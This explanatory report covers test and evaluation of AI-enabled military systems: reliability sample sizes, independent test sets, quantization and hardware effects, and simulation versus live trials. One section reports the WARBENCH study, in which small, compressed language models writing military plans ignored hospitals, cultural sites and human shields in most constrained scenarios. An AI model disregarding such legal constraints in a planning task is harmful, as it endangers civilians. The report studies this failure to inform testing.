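An alarm that is usually false can still be worth acting on. There are about 21 false alarms for each real one, so a response makes sense if ignoring a real threat would do more than 21 times as much harm as responding to a false one. Keeping masks on for another hour easily meets that threshold, but emptying a hospital may not, so a confirmatory laboratory test is useful before deciding to evacuate.

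Suppose the laboratory confirms 99% of real threats and wrongly confirms 0.1% of harmless samples. If the crew sends it every sample that sets off an alarm, the laboratory will confirm about 94 of the 95 real threats and 2 of the 1,998 false alarms, so about 98% of confirmed alarms will be real. The laboratory has to run 2,093 tests to do this, and the hospital's managers have to wait for the result.

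The laboratory cannot detect the five threats that the identifier missed, because it never receives those samples. It also misses one more, so the two steps together detect 94% of threats, slightly fewer than the identifier alone. Catching threats the identifier misses would require sending the laboratory some samples that set off no alarm, chosen at random or because the scene looked suspicious.

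The calculation also assumes that the two methods make unrelated mistakes. If the laboratory uses the same kind of laser and the same library of spectra as the identifier, both may misidentify the same pesticide. If the laboratory wrongly confirms 10% of the identifier's false alarms, only about 32% of confirmed alarms would be real. Repeating the test on the same identifier adds very little, so a confirmatory test should use a different physical principle.

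### How many trials a target needs

A 99% requirement needs a test large enough to support it. The simplest plan is a *success run*, a series of independent trials with no failures. Jose (2023) calls the formula behind it one of the most common justifications for sample sizes in pass-or-fail testing.

Let *R* be the reliability that the device must reach, meaning the chance that it succeeds in any one trial. If its true reliability is exactly *R*, the chance that it succeeds in *n* independent trials in a row is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *Rⁿ*. A worse device has a smaller chance. The testers want a device that falls short to pass only rarely, with a probability of at most 1 − *C*, where *C* is the confidence they require:

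*Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C*

Taking logarithms of both sides, and remembering that ln(*R*) is negative, which reverses the inequality when dividing by it, gives

*n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)*

Demonstrating 95% reliability at 90% confidence takes 45 trials without a failure, 99% takes 230, and 99.9% takes 2,302. Reducing the allowed failure rate to a tenth takes about ten times as many trials. "90% confidence" means that a device below the target would pass this test less than one time in ten, not that this particular device has a 90% chance of meeting the target.

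A success run is harsh on good devices. One with a true reliability of 99.9%, ten times fewer failures than the target allows, still has about a one-in-five chance of failing somewhere in 230 trials. The testers can allow for bad luck by permitting one failure. As the statistical software company JMP notes, the number of failures among independent units follows a binomial distribution, so the condition becomes

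*Rⁿ + n × (1 − R) × Rⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1 − C*

For 99% reliability at 90% confidence, this raises the number of trials from 230 to 388. The 99.9% reliable device now passes about 94% of the time instead of 79%. The chance that a good device passes is the test's *power*, which matters to suppliers as much as to customers. The department's test-planning manual calls for power alongside confidence where appropriate.

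Testers have to choose the number of permitted failures before they start. Accendo Reliability, a website for reliability engineers, explains that the zero-failure formula no longer applies once a failure occurs, and advises against changing the confidence level afterwards. Suppose a team plans 230 failure-free trials, sees one failure, and then runs another 158 to claim the result for 388 trials with one failure. A device with exactly 99% reliability now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 10% to nearly 15%. The team would report 90% confidence when the actual level is about 85%.

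### Where the assumptions break down

The formula assumes independent trials, test conditions that match real use, and a device that stays the same throughout. Engineers can roughly satisfy all three assumptions for a batch of fuses, but each is harder to satisfy for a device that uses AI.

A drone's camera may record 30 pictures a second, so it can collect 230 pictures of one parked tank in under eight seconds. These are nearly the same trial repeated, because a model that recognises the tank in one picture will usually recognise it in the next. The identifier has the same problem if a tester takes ten readings from each of 23 samples. If readings of the same sample have a correlation of 0.8, a rough correction borrowed from survey statistics treats the 230 readings as about 28 independent ones. Even if all 28 are correct, they support a reliability of only 92%. The testers should count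 different vehicles or separately prepared samples, not pictures or readings. Testing more devices does not help much either, since every copy runs the same model and tends to make the same mistakes.

The result also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose the identifier is right on 99.5% of pure substances and 80% of mixtures. If nine test samples in ten are pure, it will score about 98%. If seven samples in ten at real incidents are mixtures, it will be right about 86% of the time. American programmes record how often they expect each kind of use in a document called the mission profile, and testers can weight their samples to match.

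Matching real use exactly would make it nearly impossible to test for rare dangers, though. With 1 threat per 1,000 samples, testers would need about 230,000 samples to see 230 threats. The Department of Defense accepts that representative data may be insufficient and even counterproductive when a system must work in very rare events. It is better to test threats and harmless samples separately, each with its own target, and then combine the results using the base rate.

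A device with no network link can be changed only by someone with physical access to it, which helps with the third assumption. During development, however, engineers often correct a fault and carry on testing. A hundred clean trials before the correction and 130 after it can't be counted as 230 trials of the same system, because retraining a model to recognise one vehicle can make it worse at recognising another. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.98* (2024) requires testers who want to reuse earlier results to check whether later changes to hardware or software have affected them. For a neural network, this is hard to establish without repeating many of the trials.

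### Getting by with fewer trials

The number of possible conditions is a bigger problem than the number of trials needed in each. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists factors such as sun angle, vegetation, snow, wildlife and enemy action, and estimates that an autonomous system could easily encounter billions to trillions of combinations.

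*Combinatorial testing* reduces the number by covering every small group of conditions instead of every complete combination. Suppose the drone's limits include three kinds of light, three of weather, three backgrounds and three heights. There are 81 complete combinations, but nine are enough to include every possible pair:

| Test | Light | Weather | Background | Height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Open ground | 100 m |
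| 2 | Day | Haze | Woodland | 200 m |
| 3 | Day | Rain | Village | 300 m |
| 4 | Dusk | Clear | Woodland | 300 m |
| 5 | Dusk | Haze | Village | 100 m |
| 6 | Dusk | Rain | Open ground | 200 m |
| 7 | Night | Clear | Village | 200 m |
| 8 | Night | Haze | Open ground | 300 m |
| 9 | Night | Rain | Woodland | 100 m |

The reduction in tests grows quickly as factors are added. Ten factors with three settings each have 59,049 combinations, but about 15 tests cover every pair of settings. The method assumes that no failure needs more than two conditions at once. If the model fails only over a village, at night, in rain, these nine tests will miss it, because they include each pair of these conditions but never all three together.

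A test plan can also cover every condition without including enough trials to measure reliability in each one. If the testers spread 230 trials over the nine rows, each row gets about 25, and 25 trials without a failure support only 91% reliability in that row. Supporting 99% reliability in every row would take 2,070 trials. This is why Browne and Bailey expect that an AI system may need thousands of simulated flights or test cases where a physical system might need only a few test conditions.

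Statisticians can learn more from each trial by analysing all the rows together and estimating how much rain or darkness lowers performance. This approach, called *design of experiments*, assumes that performance follows a fairly regular pattern, so that results at 100 and 300 metres help predict performance at 200 metres. That assumption is reasonable for a radio's range but weaker for a neural network, whose output can change sharply after a small change in the input.

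*Sequential testing* saves trials by letting testers look at results as they arrive and stop early under rules fixed in advance. In the plan that allows one failure in 388 trials, they can stop at the second failure because the device can no longer pass. A device with a true reliability of 95% would reach that point after about 40 trials on average. Rejecting a device early does not reduce confidence in the result, but accepting one early does unless the plan has allowed for every look at the data. The order of the trials also matters, because if testers leave the night flights until last and stop before reaching them, they will have tested the drone only in daylight.

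Evidence from before the test can also count towards the total. The usual method, Bayesian statistics, starts with a stated belief about the device's reliability and updates it with each result. This saves many trials only if the starting belief contains real information. *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997) develops a version that starts by treating every reliability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. For a 99% target at 90% confidence, this version reduces the number of trials from 230 to 229.

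Testers can run fewer field trials if they count earlier results. For example, if they have 100 clean laboratory results and give each half the weight of a field trial, they need about 180 more trials instead of 230. They have to judge the right weight themselves, based on whether the identifier fails in the field for the same reasons as in the laboratory. If cold hands and dirty lenses cause most field failures, the laboratory results should count for much less. *Bayesian Zero-Failure Reliability Demonstration* (Rahrouh, 2005) studies systems that face several types of task and assumes that the types are independent. That assumption is the cautious one for the identifier, because success with powders may be a poor guide to success with liquids. The independent tester should set the weights before the field trials begin, because the supplier and the programme office both benefit when earlier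 results count for more.

### Whether to aim for "better than people"

Programme offices often avoid choosing a numerical target by asking for a device that beats the present human method. This is sensible in principle because the crew will keep using that method if the new device never arrives. If measurement shows that the present method misses 30% of threats, a device that misses 5% is an improvement, even though a 5% miss rate sounds alarming on its own.

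Official American advice is divided on whether to judge these systems against human performance. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends human performance standards as a baseline, but says suitable ones may not exist. Its guidebook on AI, published seven months earlier, warns that such comparisons are hard to establish. "As well as humans" could mean as well as the average person or the best one, on a typical day or the worst. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025), a presentation of the AI guidebook, calls comparative requirements for human-like tasks "problematic".

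The two positions are compatible if the programme office measures the human baseline itself. It would test typical trained operators and the drone's model on the same vehicles, in the same light and with the same time limit, and score each kind of error separately. This is seldom cheap, because detecting a small difference takes many vehicles. If operators recognise 90% of vehicles and the model recognises 93%, a test with 90% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference needs nearly 800 vehicles for the operators and as many for the model, or somewhat fewer if both are tested on the same ones. The Brazilian Air Force pilot, with its four analysts, fell far short of this number.

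Even a careful comparison of error rates can mislead if the device changes what people do, so the test should compare crews with and without the device. Suppose a fire crew's chemical test papers miss 30% of threats, but the crew trusts them so little that it takes off its masks after only one in ten harmless results. The crew is then exposed to 3% of threats. The identifier misses only 5%, but the crew trusts it enough to unmask after nine in ten harmless results, so it is exposed to 4.5% of threats. The crew is less safe with the identifier, even though the identifier misses one-sixth as many threats as the papers.

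Models also differ from people in that every copy of a model makes the same mistakes. Twenty drones with the same model will all misread the same unusual lorry, whereas tired operators will make different errors on different nights, and a colleague may catch some of them. An average score does not show this shared weakness, and an enemy who discovers it can use it against every drone.

Comparing the device with human performance works best for errors that are frequent and recoverable, such as mislabelling a vehicle that an operator will look at anyway. For the errors ranked highest in the risk assessment, such as missing a nerve agent, the programme office should also set a fixed minimum reliability that applies however badly people perform. If the present method is very poor and the need is urgent, an official may still accept a device that falls below the minimum, but should do so explicitly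 and record the shortfall.

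## Testing the model on the hardware that will carry it

A reliability target applies to the device that a crew carries, but engineers usually train and first test its model on much larger computers. They then shrink the model, convert it to another format and run it on the device's slower chip, and each step can change its answers. Testers therefore need to know how well the model handles data its makers have never seen, and how much of that performance it keeps on the device.

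### Four sets of data

The Department of Defense's procedure for operational testing of AI, Manual 5000.101, divides the examples used to build and evaluate a model into four sets.

| Set | Purpose | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fitting the model; never for judging operational performance | Developers |
| Validation | Checking progress and adjusting settings during training | Developers |
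| Test | Measuring the finished model's abilities and limits | Developers and testers, so that both measure it the same way |
| Independent test | Estimating how the model will perform in operations | Testers only |

The training, validation and test sets can all come from the same source. For the hypothetical reconnaissance drone, that might be 40 summer flights over one training range. The independent set must share no examples with the others, represent real operations and allow for faulty inputs. Its pictures might come from another region in winter, some blurred by rain on the lens.

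Testers keep this set from the developers because developers choose the version that scores best, and that score is partly luck. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of the drone's model, each of which would label 90% of vehicles correctly in the long run, and scores them on 500 pictures. If the versions' chance errors are unrelated, the winner will score about 92.5% on average, although it is no better than the rest. A score on pictures that weren't used to choose the version does not have this bias.

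Under the manual, the programme manager must give testers access to the training data, partly because they need it to tell what is new to the model. The programme manager also appoints a "trusted agent", who helps the testers build the independent test set and withhold it from the developers.

Even a secret test set becomes less reliable once testers tell developers which pictures the model got wrong, because the developers can train on similar ones, which makes the next score too high. Testers can slow this down by reporting kinds of failure, such as tanks under nets, without handing over the pictures. They also need to add new examples, and according to the manual, the independent set should grow over time.

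For video, the ban on shared examples is weaker than it looks, because a developer could train on one frame and a tester could use the next, nearly identical frame without breaking the rule. Dividing the data by flight, vehicle and place is safer.

The manual also allows synthetic data, such as computer-generated pictures, in the independent set. The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI cautions that a model trained on synthetic data will work in the real world only if the synthetic and real data share the patterns the model relies on, and that developers seldom know in advance which patterns these will be. If every generated tank casts a sharp shadow, the model may learn to rely on the shadow and fail in cloudy weather. An independent set generated by the same software would hide the problem, so testers should report scores on real and synthetic pictures separately.

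### Inputs unlike the training data

The manual requires the independent set to include some out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the data the model was trained on. For the drone, these might be a burnt-out tank, a combine harvester and a lorry under a camouflage net.

These inputs are dangerous because a typical classifier has no "unknown" output. It divides 100% of its confidence among the labels it was trained on, whatever the picture shows. Given a picture of a combine harvester, the drone's model might return 85% armoured, 10% military transport and 5% civilian. The 85% means only that the harvester fits "armoured" better than the other two labels, and the harvester may look little like any tank in the training set.

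A common remedy is to have the drone mark an object as "uncertain" when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. Testers then have to measure how often it marks unfamiliar objects and how often it marks ordinary vehicles. With a threshold of 90%, it might mark 70% of unfamiliar objects and 8% of ordinary vehicles. The manual does not specify how many unfamiliar examples to include or how many the model must handle correctly, so the programme office has to decide both from its ranking of errors.

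Training pictures without vehicles also matter. The guidebook describes "giraffing", in which a model reports giraffes that are not there because its training set contained too many pictures of them. Similarly, if nearly every training picture for the drone shows a vehicle, the model may report vehicles in empty fields.

The guidebook also recommends measuring worst-case performance separately from average performance, since a model can fail anywhere within its operating limits, not just near the edges. To find these failures, a tester can start with a view of a tank that the model labels correctly, then repeatedly change the angle, the brightness or the position of a branch, keeping each change that lowers the model's confidence, until the label is wrong. This search shows that a failure exists but not how often crews will encounter it, so its results should not be included in the reliability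 figure.

### What the manual leaves out

Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI, which includes the language models behind offline assistants. It also excludes reinforcement learning and "other advanced types of AI", which it does not define. In reinforcement learning, a model learns a strategy by trial and error, from rewards for success. The guidebook lists vehicle navigation, electronic warfare and automated defensive weapons among the uses of reinforcement learning. The manual would therefore not cover a flight controller on the drone that had been trained by reinforcement learning to avoid obstacles.

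The Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, which has entries up to 10 July 2026, still shows the manual with its original date of 9 December 2024 and no amendments. The department plans to revise its testing policies, so a programme office should check the list again before it writes a test plan.

Some guidance exists elsewhere. Two days after the manual took effect, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office announced a separate toolkit to help military organisations manage the risks of generative AI (*GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo*, 2024). The guidebook, published in February 2025, describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy" and leaves the subject to later editions. In *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, O'Brien (2025), who works for a defence contractor, argues that universities and companies test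 language models less rigorously than defence requires. She proposes an initial list of the conditions that most affect such systems.

The department has adopted generative AI on a large scale. Its own portal, GenAI.mil, had recorded almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, describes a departmental strategy from January that puts speed first. The report also examines military uses of AI, including agentic AI, in which models carry out tasks in several steps.

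Programmes must still test despite the exclusion, because Memorandum 11 requires testing of AI in national security work generally. But the exclusion leaves each programme that buys an offline language model to design its own test procedure, which will make the results hard to compare. The four-set method only partly helps, because a supplier who builds on somebody else's language model rarely knows everything in its training data and so cannot guarantee that a test question was not included.

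### How quantization changes an answer

Quantization rounds a model's parameters to a small set of permitted values. Four bits can represent 16 values. A simple scheme uses 15 of them, the whole numbers from −7 to 7, and multiplies each by a step size shared by a group of parameters. The step size is the largest absolute value in the group divided by 7.

Take a tiny model with four parameters: 0.70, −0.32, 0.04 and 0.16. The step is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10. Dividing each parameter by the step gives 7, −3.2, 0.4 and 1.6, which round to 7, −3, 0 and 2. The device stores those whole numbers and multiplies them by 0.10 when it needs them. With 8 bits, the whole numbers run from −127 to 127, so the step is much finer. To score a picture, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds up the results:

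| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | |
| Original parameters | 0.70 | −0.32 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Stored at 8 bits | 0.7000 | −0.3197 | 0.0386 | 0.1598 | 0.336 |
| Stored at 4 bits | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

With a detection threshold of 0.32, the original and 8-bit versions would report an armoured vehicle, but the 4-bit version would not. In a real model, with millions or billions of parameters, many of the rounding errors cancel out, which is why quantization works. Answers that were close to the threshold are the most likely to change.

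One very large parameter can make rounding much less accurate for the rest of its group. If the first parameter were 7.0, the step would be 1.0 and the other three would all round to zero. Practical methods therefore use small groups, each with its own step, or space the permitted values unevenly, so two models stored at 4 bits may have lost quite different amounts of information. Developers can also imitate the rounding during training so that it affects the model less.

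The manual requires testers to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model, but sets no limit on how much performance the model may lose. It also allows them to run the model in a planned simulation instead of on the planned hardware. A simulation may reproduce the rounding, but it will probably not show what happens when the chip gets hot.

Testers should run the original and the compressed model on the same pictures and count the answers that change. Suppose the original version of the drone's model labels 1,900 of 2,000 vehicles correctly (95%) and the compressed version labels 1,880 correctly (94%). The compressed version might have mislabelled 60 vehicles that the original got right and correctly labelled 40 that the original got wrong. If 34 of those 60 were armoured vehicles at night, the compressed version would have a serious fault that the one-point drop in accuracy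 doesn't show.

Developers should also check any threshold set for the original model, because compression can shift the scores. An alarm threshold of 0.32, for example, may need to change to 0.29. Developers should choose the new value using the validation set, never the independent test set.

### Heat, batteries and different chips

A chip that gets too hot slows itself down to avoid damage. The model still gives the same answer to the same picture, but the drone processes fewer pictures each second. Suppose a lorry is visible for half a second through a gap in the trees. A cool chip running at 20 pictures a second processes ten pictures of it, while a hot chip running at 8 processes four. If the software reports a vehicle only after five matching labels, it won't report the lorry when the chip is hot. A two-minute test on an office desk would not reveal this, so the speed test should last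 as long as a mission, at the highest temperature in the operating limits.

The computer's power draw affects battery life more when the battery powers little else. If the drone has a 100 watt-hour battery, its motors draw 185 watts and its computer draws 15, it can fly for 30 minutes. Cutting the computer's draw to 7 watts adds little more than a minute of flight, which is hardly worth a slower model. For the invented chemical identifier, the computer could be the largest load. With a 20 watt-hour battery, a 5-watt computer and 3 watts for everything else, the identifier lasts two and a half hours. If the computer sleeps nine-tenths of the time, using almost no power, the battery lasts nearly six hours, but the computer's wake-up time then counts towards the 30 seconds allowed for an answer.

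Cold batteries deliver less power, so some devices slow the chip. Others switch to a power-saving mode when the charge runs low. Testers should therefore repeat the speed test in the cold with a nearly empty battery.

The choice of chip can make a tenfold difference to speed. FitzGerald and colleagues timed the base model of EdgeRunner 20B on three machines. It produced 262 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second on a desktop graphics card, 95 on a high-end MacBook Pro and 23 on a MacBook Air. They estimate from their military questions that an average answer, including the model's reasoning, is 2,625 tokens long. That would take about 10 seconds on the desktop card, 28 on the MacBook Pro and nearly two minutes on the MacBook Air. They consider the laptops fast enough for most uses. That is plausible for someone checking a regulation, but two minutes is a long time for a medic with a bleeding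 patient. The MacBook Air also has no fan, so it may slow down during a long session.

The chip a model runs on can change its answers as well as delay them. Computers round after each calculation, so the order of the calculations matters. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. The same model can therefore give different answers for a borderline picture on two chips that add the same numbers in a different order.

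Conversion software can cause larger errors, for example by swapping the red and blue channels of an image or resizing the image differently. Engineers can easily catch these mistakes by running a few hundred images through the original and converted models and comparing the scores.

### Legal compliance at 16, 8 and 4 bits

In a test of military planning, quantization changed much more than a few borderline answers. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries, places and weapons removed, and asked each model to write a plan of action. Some scenarios imposed legal constraints by placing a military target beside a hospital or a cultural site, or by involving human shields. The *compliance score* is the share of such constraints that a model's plans respected, and *decision quality* rates the plans'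 tactics from 0 to 1.

The team ran three small models on a gaming laptop at three levels of precision:

| Model | Compliance score at 16 / 8 / 4 bits | Decision quality at 16 / 8 / 4 bits | Average seconds per plan at 16 / 8 / 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% / 23.5% / 12.0% | 0.22 / 0.18 / 0.12 | 28.5 / 22.1 / 18.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% / 27.0% / 14.5% | 0.19 / 0.18 / 0.15 | 31.2 / 24.5 / 20.3 |
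| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% / 19.0% / 7.5% | 0.17 / 0.15 / 0.10 | 26.8 / 20.4 / 17.1 |

At 16 bits, all three small models broke the law of war in more than six of every ten cases where they could, which already made them unfit to plan attacks. At 4 bits, Llama-3.2-3B broke it in more than nine of every ten. The six large models, which ran in data centres, had compliance scores of 76% to 92%. Choosing a small model therefore lowered compliance by at least 37 percentage points, and storing that model at 4 bits lowered it by about 23 more.

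Li and colleagues' compliance scores fall by roughly 12 points from 16 to 8 bits and another 12 from 8 to 4, a steadier decline than the sudden collapse they describe at 4 bits. The loss at 8 bits is surprising, because engineers generally expect 8-bit storage to reduce a language model's performance very little. Another team should repeat this measurement before anyone treats the result as a general rule.

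The team concludes that compression damages a model's ethical safeguards faster than its general ability. Llama's compliance score fell by three-quarters, while its decision quality fell by about two-fifths. But the team also found that most violations happened because a model failed to notice the legal constraint, which suggests a simpler explanation. A compressed model that overlooks more details in a long scenario will overlook more hospitals, even if compression has no special effect on its safeguards.

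Fewer than 15% of the 4-bit plans were ready within five seconds, the study's limit for urgent decisions. The laptop's graphics chip can draw about 150 watts, ten times as much as the drone's whole computer, so a small field device would probably be slower still. However, no staff officer could write a detailed plan in five seconds either, so the limit would be fairer for a one-line warning.

The study's team also removed parts of each scenario or inserted contradictory reports. The models seldom responded more cautiously or asked for clarification, and they tended to pick one of the contradictory reports and ignore the other. A programme office buying a language model could run the same test with its own manuals and messages, and count how often the model responds that it does not know.

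### Why EdgeRunner 20B seems to contradict this

EdgeRunner 20B also stores most of its parameters at 4 bits, but it matched GPT-5 on most of its supplier's military questions. It did significantly worse only on combat medicine at the highest reasoning setting and on general military knowledge at the lowest. These results do not contradict WARBENCH, because the two studies measured different things.

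The most important difference is the task. EdgeRunner's questions have a correct answer in an official publication, and FitzGerald and colleagues trained the model on 1.6 million question-and-answer records drawn from military documents. WARBENCH required an original plan that balanced tactics against the law. A model trained to answer questions from military documents may do that well and still be poor at making such plans.

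EdgeRunner 20B also has five to seven times as many parameters as the small WARBENCH models, which had no special military training. Two of those models date from 2024, and newer ones of the same size would probably do better. The studies also used different 4-bit formats. More importantly, FitzGerald and colleagues did not publish a comparison of their model at 16 and 4 bits. Their results show that a 4-bit model can do well on these questions, but not how much compression lowered the model's scores.

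WARBENCH gives absolute scores, but FitzGerald and colleagues publish only error rates relative to GPT-5's. If one model makes 1.7 times as many errors as another, the rates could be 3.4% and 2%, or 34% and 20%. A buyer who needs 99% reliability cannot tell from these relative rates whether either model is reliable enough.

Both studies used AI models to grade the answers. Li and colleagues had military-law experts write checklists for three AI judges, and compared the judges' grades with those of human experts on 27 scenarios. The judges agreed with the experts much more often with the checklists than without them, reaching 85% to 93% of cases. Errors of this size could shift a score by several points, but they are unlikely to explain a fall from 31.0% to 7.5%. FitzGerald and colleagues used one AI judge and report no similar check against people on the military questions.

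EdgeRunner's tests are also less independent than the manual would require for the models it covers. An expert wrote the 142 cyber questions from scratch, but the other three sets came from the same process that generated the training data, with different instructions. The company removed questions that closely matched training records, and three Army officers reviewed the rest. In the manual's terms, these three sets are more like a test set than an independent set. The paper mentions the officers' long military experience but no medical training, which matters because 446 of the questions are on combat medicine.

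More reasoning did not always help. On those medical questions, EdgeRunner's error rate rose with its reasoning setting, from 22% above that of GPT-5 on medium when EdgeRunner was set to low, to 32% above at medium and 52% above at high. In WARBENCH, by contrast, reasoning before answering raised Qwen3.5-4B's compliance score from 38.5% to 42.4%. Testers should use the reasoning setting the crew will use, and the supplier should either lock that setting or test every setting users can select.

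A fair way to settle the apparent disagreement would be to run EdgeRunner 20B on the WARBENCH scenarios and the small models on EdgeRunner's questions, testing each model at both 16-bit and 4-bit precision. Until then, buyers should give little weight to either result when buying for a different task.

### What the Brazilian pilot shows about memory

The Brazilian Air Force pilot shows how much the headline result depends on the settings. Dantas and colleagues report that their offline system answered eight of ten questions correctly, which matched only the lowest-scoring of the four analysts. The other three analysts answered all ten correctly.

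The system took 7.1 minutes when the model gave only the letter of its answer. When the same model also gave a short justification, which Dantas and colleagues consider essential for checking its work, it took 20.3 minutes. The fastest analyst took 15 minutes and got the same score.

The delay came partly from memory. The model's 14 billion parameters need 7 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, and the laptop's graphics chip had 8 gigabytes for the model and everything else. The model did not fit, so the laptop had to keep moving data between its main memory and the graphics chip. An 8-billion-parameter model did fit, and took about 3 seconds per question without a justification, compared with 43 for the larger model. It got seven of the ten questions right, or five when it had to justify its answers. Ten questions are too few to show that the justifications caused the difference, and the team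 also changed a setting that controls randomness. The effect of memory on speed is much clearer, and a buyer can test it in an afternoon.

The WARBENCH, EdgeRunner and Brazilian results concern language models, and none measures how well a vision model recognises vehicles on a small computer. A vision model outputs a label instead of hundreds of words, so it can be far smaller and faster, and 4-bit storage may affect it quite differently. The drone's programme office therefore needs measurements of its own model on the chip the drone will carry.

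### A test sheet for the drone's model

The limits and results in the sheet below are invented for illustration. The testers have stored the pictures on the drone's computer and run the 8-bit version of the model that the supplier intends to field. They have not yet used the camera or flown the drone. The independent set contains 2,000 vehicles: 400 armoured by day, 400 armoured at night, 1,000 civilian and 200 military transport. Each error limit applies at 90% confidence, so the measured rate has to be clearly below it.

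| Check | Limit | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model file, precision and software match the version for fielding | Exact match | Exact match | Pass |
| Flights, vehicles and places shared with the developers' data | None | None | Pass |
| Armoured vehicles missed by day | 5% | 12 of 400 (3%) | Pass |
| Armoured vehicles missed at night | 5% | 40 of 400 (10%); the original model missed 12 | Fail |
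| Civilian vehicles labelled armoured or military transport | 2% | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | Pass |
| Unfamiliar objects labelled armoured or military transport without an "uncertain" mark | 10% | 21 of 300 (7%) | Pass |
| Correct answers lost through compression | Review every one | 60 lost, of which 34 were armoured vehicles at night | Investigate |
| Speed during 30 minutes at 40°C | At least 10 pictures a second throughout | 20 at first, 8 after 18 minutes | Fail |
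| Speed at −10°C with 20% battery charge | At least 10 pictures a second | 14 | Pass |
| Same pictures on five drones | Identical labels | Identical | Pass |

The original model met the night limit, so compression probably caused that failure. The developers could store the most sensitive parameters at 16 bits or retrain the model to tolerate the rounding. Either change creates a new model, so the testers would have to repeat every test on the sheet, with new night pictures if the developers have seen the ones it missed. Storing more parameters at 16 bits would also increase the workload on the chip, which is already too slow when hot. If the drone has to fly next month, the programme office may have to restrict it to daylight and cooler weather.

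## Trying the complete system in the laboratory and the field

The testers of the hypothetical reconnaissance drone ran its model on the drone's own computer, but with stored pictures. In flight, the model depends on a moving camera, navigation software, a radio and an operator. Faults can arise in any of these or in the connections between them.

### Why parts that work can fail together

Suppose a patrol gets a useful warning only if the camera takes a sharp picture, the model labels the vehicle, the navigation software works out where it is, the radio delivers the message, and the operator reads it correctly. If each of these five steps succeeds 98% of the time and the failures are unrelated, the whole sequence works only about 90% of the time.

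A fault can also arise from the way two parts work together, even if each meets its specification. The drone calculates a vehicle's position from its own position and the angle of its camera. If the camera is tilting at 20 degrees a second, and the software pairs each picture with an angle reading from a tenth of a second earlier, the angle is wrong by 2 degrees. For a drone 300 metres up, looking down at 45 degrees, this shifts the reported position by about 20 metres, which could be the distance from a road to the farmyard beside it. Tests on stored pictures would never reveal this fault because the camera isn't moving during them.

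To trace such a fault, testers need records from inside the system. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends logging the sensor data, the software's interpretation of it and the resulting decisions, so that testers can distinguish a coding error from poor training data or a faulty sensor. Logging takes computing time, so if engineers switch it off when the drone enters service, the drone's timing may differ from that in the trials.

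### From simulation to ordinary users

According to the guidebook, no single kind of trial is enough. Methods that cover a huge number of situations do so by simplifying them, while the most realistic trials are slow and expensive. Testers should therefore start with many cheap trials of individual components and use the results to choose a few expensive trials of the whole system.

In a pure simulation, the drone, the ground, the weather and the vehicles are all software. The guidebook suggests that simulations running faster than real time can cover trillions of scenarios. Ten thousand computers, each running one-minute scenarios at 1,000 times real speed, would take about 69 days to run one trillion. The guidebook also notes that some control software may run only at its normal speed, in which case the same job would take about 190 years. Even a few thousand simulated flights can expose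 mistakes in logic, such as a drone that flies back and forth between two vehicles until its battery runs out. Simulations cannot reveal the effect of anything the simulator's makers left out, such as dust on the lens.

Next, engineers connect the drone's real computer to the simulator, which feeds it artificial pictures and navigation readings as fast as they would arrive in flight. This shows whether the computer makes decisions in time. It is also the cheapest stage at which to cause faults on purpose, because a tester can delay the angle readings or restart the computer mid-flight without losing a drone. But the pictures are still artificial, and the computer on the bench isn't exposed to the vibration of real flight.

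On a closed range, the real drone flies past real vehicles. The testers know the right answer for every pass because they parked the vehicles themselves, and they can repeat a pass that went wrong. However, a range usually has only a few vehicles and one kind of landscape, and its safety rules may forbid flying in the weather that causes the most trouble.

Testers can add simulated opponents to a real flight. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reported in December 2026 that an uncrewed American combat aircraft had fired a real missile at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. Such a shot can test the weapons bay, the missile's release and the aircraft's handling as the missile leaves, but it cannot show whether the aircraft's sensors would have found a real target.

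In operational trials, typical users take the system on a realistic mission alongside the people and equipment it will work with. These trials can reveal problems that engineers did not think to simulate, such as a soldier launching a drone in the wrong mode because two menu items look alike. The trials are too few to measure rare failures, and according to the guidebook, some enemy actions are hard to imitate fully.

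### Checking a simulation against live results

A simulation is useful only if it predicts what happens in live trials. DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, considers live data necessary to validate and update digital models.

To check the drone's simulator, testers could fly 30 live missions, record the wind, light and terrain each time, and enter those conditions into the simulator. They should compare the spread of the results as well as the average, as the guidebook advises. Suppose the simulated drone first recognises a tank at an average of 620 metres and the real one at 610. The averages nearly match, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 40 metres in the simulator and 120 metres in the air. If the patrol needs recognition at 500 metres or more, and the distances follow a bell-shaped curve, the simulated drone would fall short about once in 740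 passes and the real one in about 18% of passes.

According to the guidebook, when live and simulated results conflict, the simulation's assumptions are usually at fault. Here the simulator might omit the shimmer of hot air, which blurs distant vehicles on some days. The engineers would have to add it and rerun the earlier simulated flights. They should also keep some of the live missions out of this work, just as testers keep the independent test set from developers. Even then, a simulator that predicts daytime flights well may predict night flights poorly.

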